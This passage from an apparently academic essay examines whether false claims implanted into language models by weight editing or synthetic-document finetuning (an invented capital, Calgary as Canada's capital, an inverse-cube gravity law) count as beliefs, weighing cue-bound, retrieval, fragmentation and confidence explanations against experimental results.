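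*AGM-Bench* gives some support to the second cause. It tested how seven models revised beliefs in 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios. The models usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they also changed more than they needed to and gave up unrelated beliefs. After several revisions, they kept information that a later step had withdrawn. One of the models was o3-mini, whose weights outsiders can't edit, so editing methods can't explain all such errors. For translation, however, the first cause looks more important. Baichuan2-7B could use an English fact in Chinese when the fact was in its prompt, but not when ROME had edited the fact into its weights.

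### Five readings and what they predict

The same set of hits and misses can have several explanations, which make different predictions about which queries the model will miss and what it will answer instead of "Calgary".

| Reading | Which questions fail | What the model says instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-bound association | Those without the trained cues, even if they mean the same, and those that need an inference | The old answer, or nothing useful if there was none |
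| Stored fact, failed retrieval | Whole request forms, including for other facts learned in the same way | The old answer or a blank, until a hint that doesn't contain the answer brings the claim back |
| Separate fragments | Those on one side of a boundary that the tester can name beforehand, such as a language or a kind of task | A steady rival answer with matching consequences, such as Ottawa and Ontario |
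| Low or divided confidence | If low, any question some of the time. If divided, questions in certain contexts | If low, a mixture of answers and hedges. If divided, different confident answers in different contexts |
| In-between belief | Any substantial share of them | Anything |

The last row rules out almost nothing, because "in-between belief" describes a pattern without explaining it. Failed retrieval, fragments and divided confidence could each produce an in-between belief, so a tester can accept any of these explanations and still use the label. The explanation that does compete with belief is a cue-bound association.

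Unfortunately, a cue-bound association and a stored fact with failed retrieval look very similar from outside. In both, the claim appears after the right cue and not after others. Two further tests could separate them. A model that has stored a fact should be able to reason from it once it has recalled it, whereas an association supplies a word and nothing more. An association may also supply the word where it doesn't belong. If an edited model continues "The capital of Canada is not" with "Calgary", it has probably learned to follow certain words with a name. (The unedited model needs the same test with "Ottawa", since language models can be careless with "not" in general.)

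### Four cases

Pythia-410M could give an invented country's capital after the training phrasing, but never after a list entry until Jang and colleagues replaced one hidden state. The model nearly always answered correctly after the training phrasing, so low confidence doesn't explain the failure. Fragmented beliefs don't explain it either, because the model had no rival answer for an invented country. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the facts but couldn't retrieve them from a list entry.

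That is probably the best description, but the association reading also offers a good explanation. If training attached "Osk" to the state that "The capital of Velloria is" produces, then the swap worked by supplying a copy of that state, which was the missing cue. To decide between the two readings, one would have to teach the model separately a fact about Osk, such as which river it lies on, then restore the state and ask which river Velloria's capital lies on. Jang and colleagues measured only whether the model produced the capital.

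Failed retrieval is a poor explanation for reversal failures. If a model had a fact but couldn't retrieve it, some general fix should help. But Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reversal worked only if training had made the model predict the source entity, which amounts to teaching it the reversed fact separately. The simplest explanation is that a model trained in one direction has nothing to retrieve in the other.

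Of the five readings, a cue-bound association fits best. A fragment is supposed to be a body of answers that fit together, and a single link from Velloria to Osk is hardly that. Failing the reverse question counts against belief more than a missed inference would, because "Osk is the capital of Velloria" restates the trained claim rather than following from it. Still, the forward link can serve some of the functions of a belief. A model that can name each country's capital could answer the reverse question by going through the countries, and models do seem to do something like this when given the options.

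When Verma and colleagues used AlphaEdit to edit Llama-3.1-8B in English, the new CounterFact answer became more probable than the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but in only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Asking a question in Hindi gives no reason to be less sure of the answer, even though this gradual decline resembles falling confidence. With ROME, how well an edit carried over depended on how closely the model's internal key for the foreign name resembled the edited key, as one would expect if the edit had tied the answer to a particular cue. Bringing the keys closer together did not recover the answer in Hindi, which suggests that retrieval was not the only problem.

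Verma and colleagues asked whether models keep facts in a form shared by all languages, in which case an edit made in one language should spread to the others. These edits didn't reach such a form, though the model may still have one. This is the clearest failed edit of the four, but distance between languages doesn't by itself make an implanted claim fail, since claims from English synthetic documents also held in Russian, Arabic and Korean.

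The gravity model used the inverse cube law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. A cue-bound association explains this poorly, because the law affected the model's estimates about distant planets, even though these had little in common with any trained sentence. Fragments explain it well, because the model's behaviour differs between calculating and criticising, and it has a definite alternative, Newton's law, to use when criticising.

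Divided confidence deserves a better hearing here than it gets in the language case, because a request to find an error is itself evidence. Suppose that a text makes five independent claims, and a reader is 70% sure of the inverse cube law and 99% sure of each of the other four. If someone tells the reader that exactly one claim is wrong, the probability that it is the law becomes

0.3 × 0.99⁴ / (0.3 × 0.99⁴ + 0.7 × 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³) ≈ 0.91

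Even a reader who was 95% sure of the law should now think it the most likely error, with a probability of 57%. So the model's criticism is compatible with a fairly strong belief in the law. Adding a more obvious mistake to the text would help to distinguish the two explanations. A reader who merely picks the weakest claim would choose the new mistake and might not object to the law, while a model with a separate "critical" fragment should object to both.

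Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal representations of ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. The classifiers labeled most SDF claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except for egregious claims, the group that includes the gravity law. Of the four cases, the gravity law looks most like an in-between belief, because it guides the model's work on a wide range of tasks but also fails on a wide range.

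### Facts that nobody implanted

The strongest argument against dismissing patchy implanted claims as failed edits is that models' knowledge of ordinary facts is also patchy. BERT-large gave inconsistent answers when queries about facts from its original training were paraphrased, and GPT-4 could name many celebrities' parents but could not name the children when given the parents. If such gaps ruled out belief, they would rule out much of what we normally say models know.

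Hase and colleagues provide a cleaner example, because they trained their model on a made-up world and knew everything in its training data. Before any edit, the model had memorised more than 90% of the facts but did not assign coherent probabilities to logically related sentences. For a fact and the same fact followed by "is true", its error was 0.40, where zero would be perfect coherence. Editing raised this error to 0.52 and hardly changed the errors for sentences with "not", "and" or "or", so most of the incoherence was there before the edit. However, the model was tiny and apparently never learned what these words mean, so the result may not apply to larger models.

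A sceptic could use the same argument to conclude that models don't believe ordinary facts either. But that objection wouldn't be specific to implanted claims, and this section's question would become a small part of the much larger question of whether models have beliefs at all.

A better reply is that the gaps differ in size. A capable model will probably name Paris as the capital of France in any common language or layout. If it gives the implanted answer, Calgary, in only half of them, its trouble with obscure celebrities doesn't make the two cases equal. The celebrity example shows that gaps alone don't disqualify a belief, but not how many gaps are acceptable. Judging how many requires a comparison with natural facts of similar familiarity.

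### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

Contradictory answers could mean that a model is irrational, or that rationality is the wrong standard for it, as it is for a toaster. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that whether that standard applies depends on how the model was trained.

Their argument starts from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, while someone who only imagines it is not. Since the world contains no contradictions, beliefs should not contradict one another. The internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text are supposed to match the text instead, and because people contradict each other, a model that reproduces their contradictions is predicting well. Such a model may therefore represent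 the world without having beliefs.

According to Hofweber and colleagues, further training can change this. Rewarding a model for truthful answers makes truth part of what its internal states are for, and those states can then be beliefs. Connecting the model to the world through a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might do the same. Coherence norms then apply to the model's beliefs however it acquired them, including through editing. An edit doesn't give the model a reason to change its mind, but the resulting state should still be coherent.

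If they are right, the four cases don't all concern belief. Pythia-410M only predicts text, so it would have no beliefs, not even in-between ones, and its failure on the list entry couldn't be a defect in one. This is a problem because that experiment is the best evidence for failed retrieval. The gravity model started from a chat version of Llama whose training presumably rewarded true answers. Conflicting answers from that model would be a fault in its beliefs and wouldn't prove that it has none.

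On this account, a state is a belief because training selected it for its truth, but the people who implanted the gravity law selected it knowing it was false. Hofweber and colleagues would presumably reply that the model as a whole still aims at truth, and that a false belief is one that fails at this aim. That reply is plausible for a claim the model uses in its reasoning, but less plausible for a rank-one change to a single matrix, made only so that "Calgary" would follow certain words.

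They also offer a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition p. Ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the answers that agree, as(p), and of all those that disagree, ds(p), and calculate

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If the model agrees with probability 0.60, disagrees with probability 0.15 and otherwise avoids the question, its degree of belief is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8.

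This measure makes one kind of patchiness easy to judge. In experiments by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, models that had learned a new answer to a question often still accepted the old one. Suppose the Calgary model has a degree of belief of 0.8 that Calgary is the capital of Canada and 0.8 that Ottawa is. By an argument from the philosopher James Joyce, on which Hofweber and colleagues rely, these degrees of belief are flawed because 0.5 for each would be closer to the truth whether the capital is Calgary, Ottawa or neither. The error for each claim is the squared distance between the degree of belief and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If one of the two cities is the capital, the total error is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 for the model's degrees of belief and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 for 0.5 each. If neither is the capital, the totals are 1.28 and 0.50.

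The measure is less useful for deciding between the five readings. Asking the question in German may produce a different number, and the formula doesn't determine which one is the model's real degree of belief. The formula also assumes that the model answers sincerely.

Hofweber and colleagues see a further obstacle to testing how rational a model is. A chat model is trained first on contradictory text and then with rewards for truth, so when it contradicts itself, it may be failing to be coherent or accurately imitating the text it learned from. They suggest training on text whose consistency the researchers control, as in the made-up world. They describe that experiment fairly favourably because the model's probabilities seemed to follow the amount of inconsistency in its training text. The paper reporting the experiment, which shares four authors with theirs, instead stresses that the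 model broke basic rules of probability before and after editing.

### Answers that need an intervention

A dispositionalist would naturally object that Pythia-410M's restored answers aren't evidence of belief. On this view, a belief is a tendency of the model as it is, and the model as it is fails on the list entry. Similarly, a person who would believe something after brain surgery doesn't believe it yet. A researcher with enough freedom to alter the model's internal states could also make it produce almost any word.

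But the intervention did not contain the answer. Jang and colleagues got almost the same result with a state taken from a question about a different country, so the capitals must have come from the model's weights. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what the model had stored, which is what a representationalist wants to know.

For the dispositionalist, an ordinary change of wording matters more than a swap of internal states. Without any such intervention, the same model gave the correct capital when the list entry ended in "is" instead of a colon. The swap helps explain why this tendency doesn't extend to the colon, but the unaided model still fails there. A fair description of the model has to include both the success and the failure.

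Repairs that involve more training are weaker evidence that a claim was already present, since training can add what was missing. A model that reverses a claim after practising the reverse direction may have learned the reverse during that practice. To show that the claim was present beforehand, a researcher should use a repair that contains neither the claim nor its answer, and check that the same repair does nothing for a claim the model never learned.

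### People need cues too

People also depend on cues to recall things. Someone may remember a telephone number only with a keypad under their fingers, and Schwitzgebel could still recognise an old number that he could no longer recite. We don't usually conclude that such people never knew the number. So a model's failure to produce a claim in an unfamiliar layout isn't enough to show that it lacks the belief.

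The comparison works best for blank failures, where the model can't retrieve an answer and has no other to give. It works less well when the model confidently gives the old answer, because a person who says "Ottawa" without hesitation isn't struggling to remember "Calgary". It doesn't help much with translation either. According to research on bilingual people cited by Verma and colleagues, the brain processes the words of each language separately but largely shares their meanings, so a bilingual person who learns in English that a capital has moved could normally say so in German too. The comparison fits reversal moderately well, since people also find it harder but rarely fail at it completely.

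### Is "in-between" only a label?

If a model answers Calgary half the time and Ottawa the other half, calling its state an in-between belief may seem only to restate the score. Moore and Botterill similarly objected that Schwitzgebel's account of in-between belief in people leaves their dispositions unexplained.

The complaint is fair when the description comes after the results and covers only the questions already asked, but it is weaker when the description predicts how the model will behave on new tasks. Suppose the description is that the gravity model uses the inverse cube law when it needs a law to calculate with, and rejects the law when its task is to find faults. The model should then use the false law when it writes code to simulate a satellite's orbit, and object to it when it reviews someone else's code for the same simulation. If those predictions hold for tasks nobody used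 in writing the description, the description has captured something real about the model.

The word "belief" adds something to the profile here, because both parts of the profile describe how the model takes gravity to behave, across code, estimates and essays that share hardly any wording. A list of trigger words would not have predicted that. For Pythia-410M, however, the last few tokens of the request predicted success better than its meaning did, and a description in terms of cues is both shorter and more accurate. As a rough rule for other implanted claims, a tester could write one profile in terms of the wording of the questions and another in terms of what the model takes to be true, use both to predict new answers, and speak of an in-between belief only if the second predicts better.
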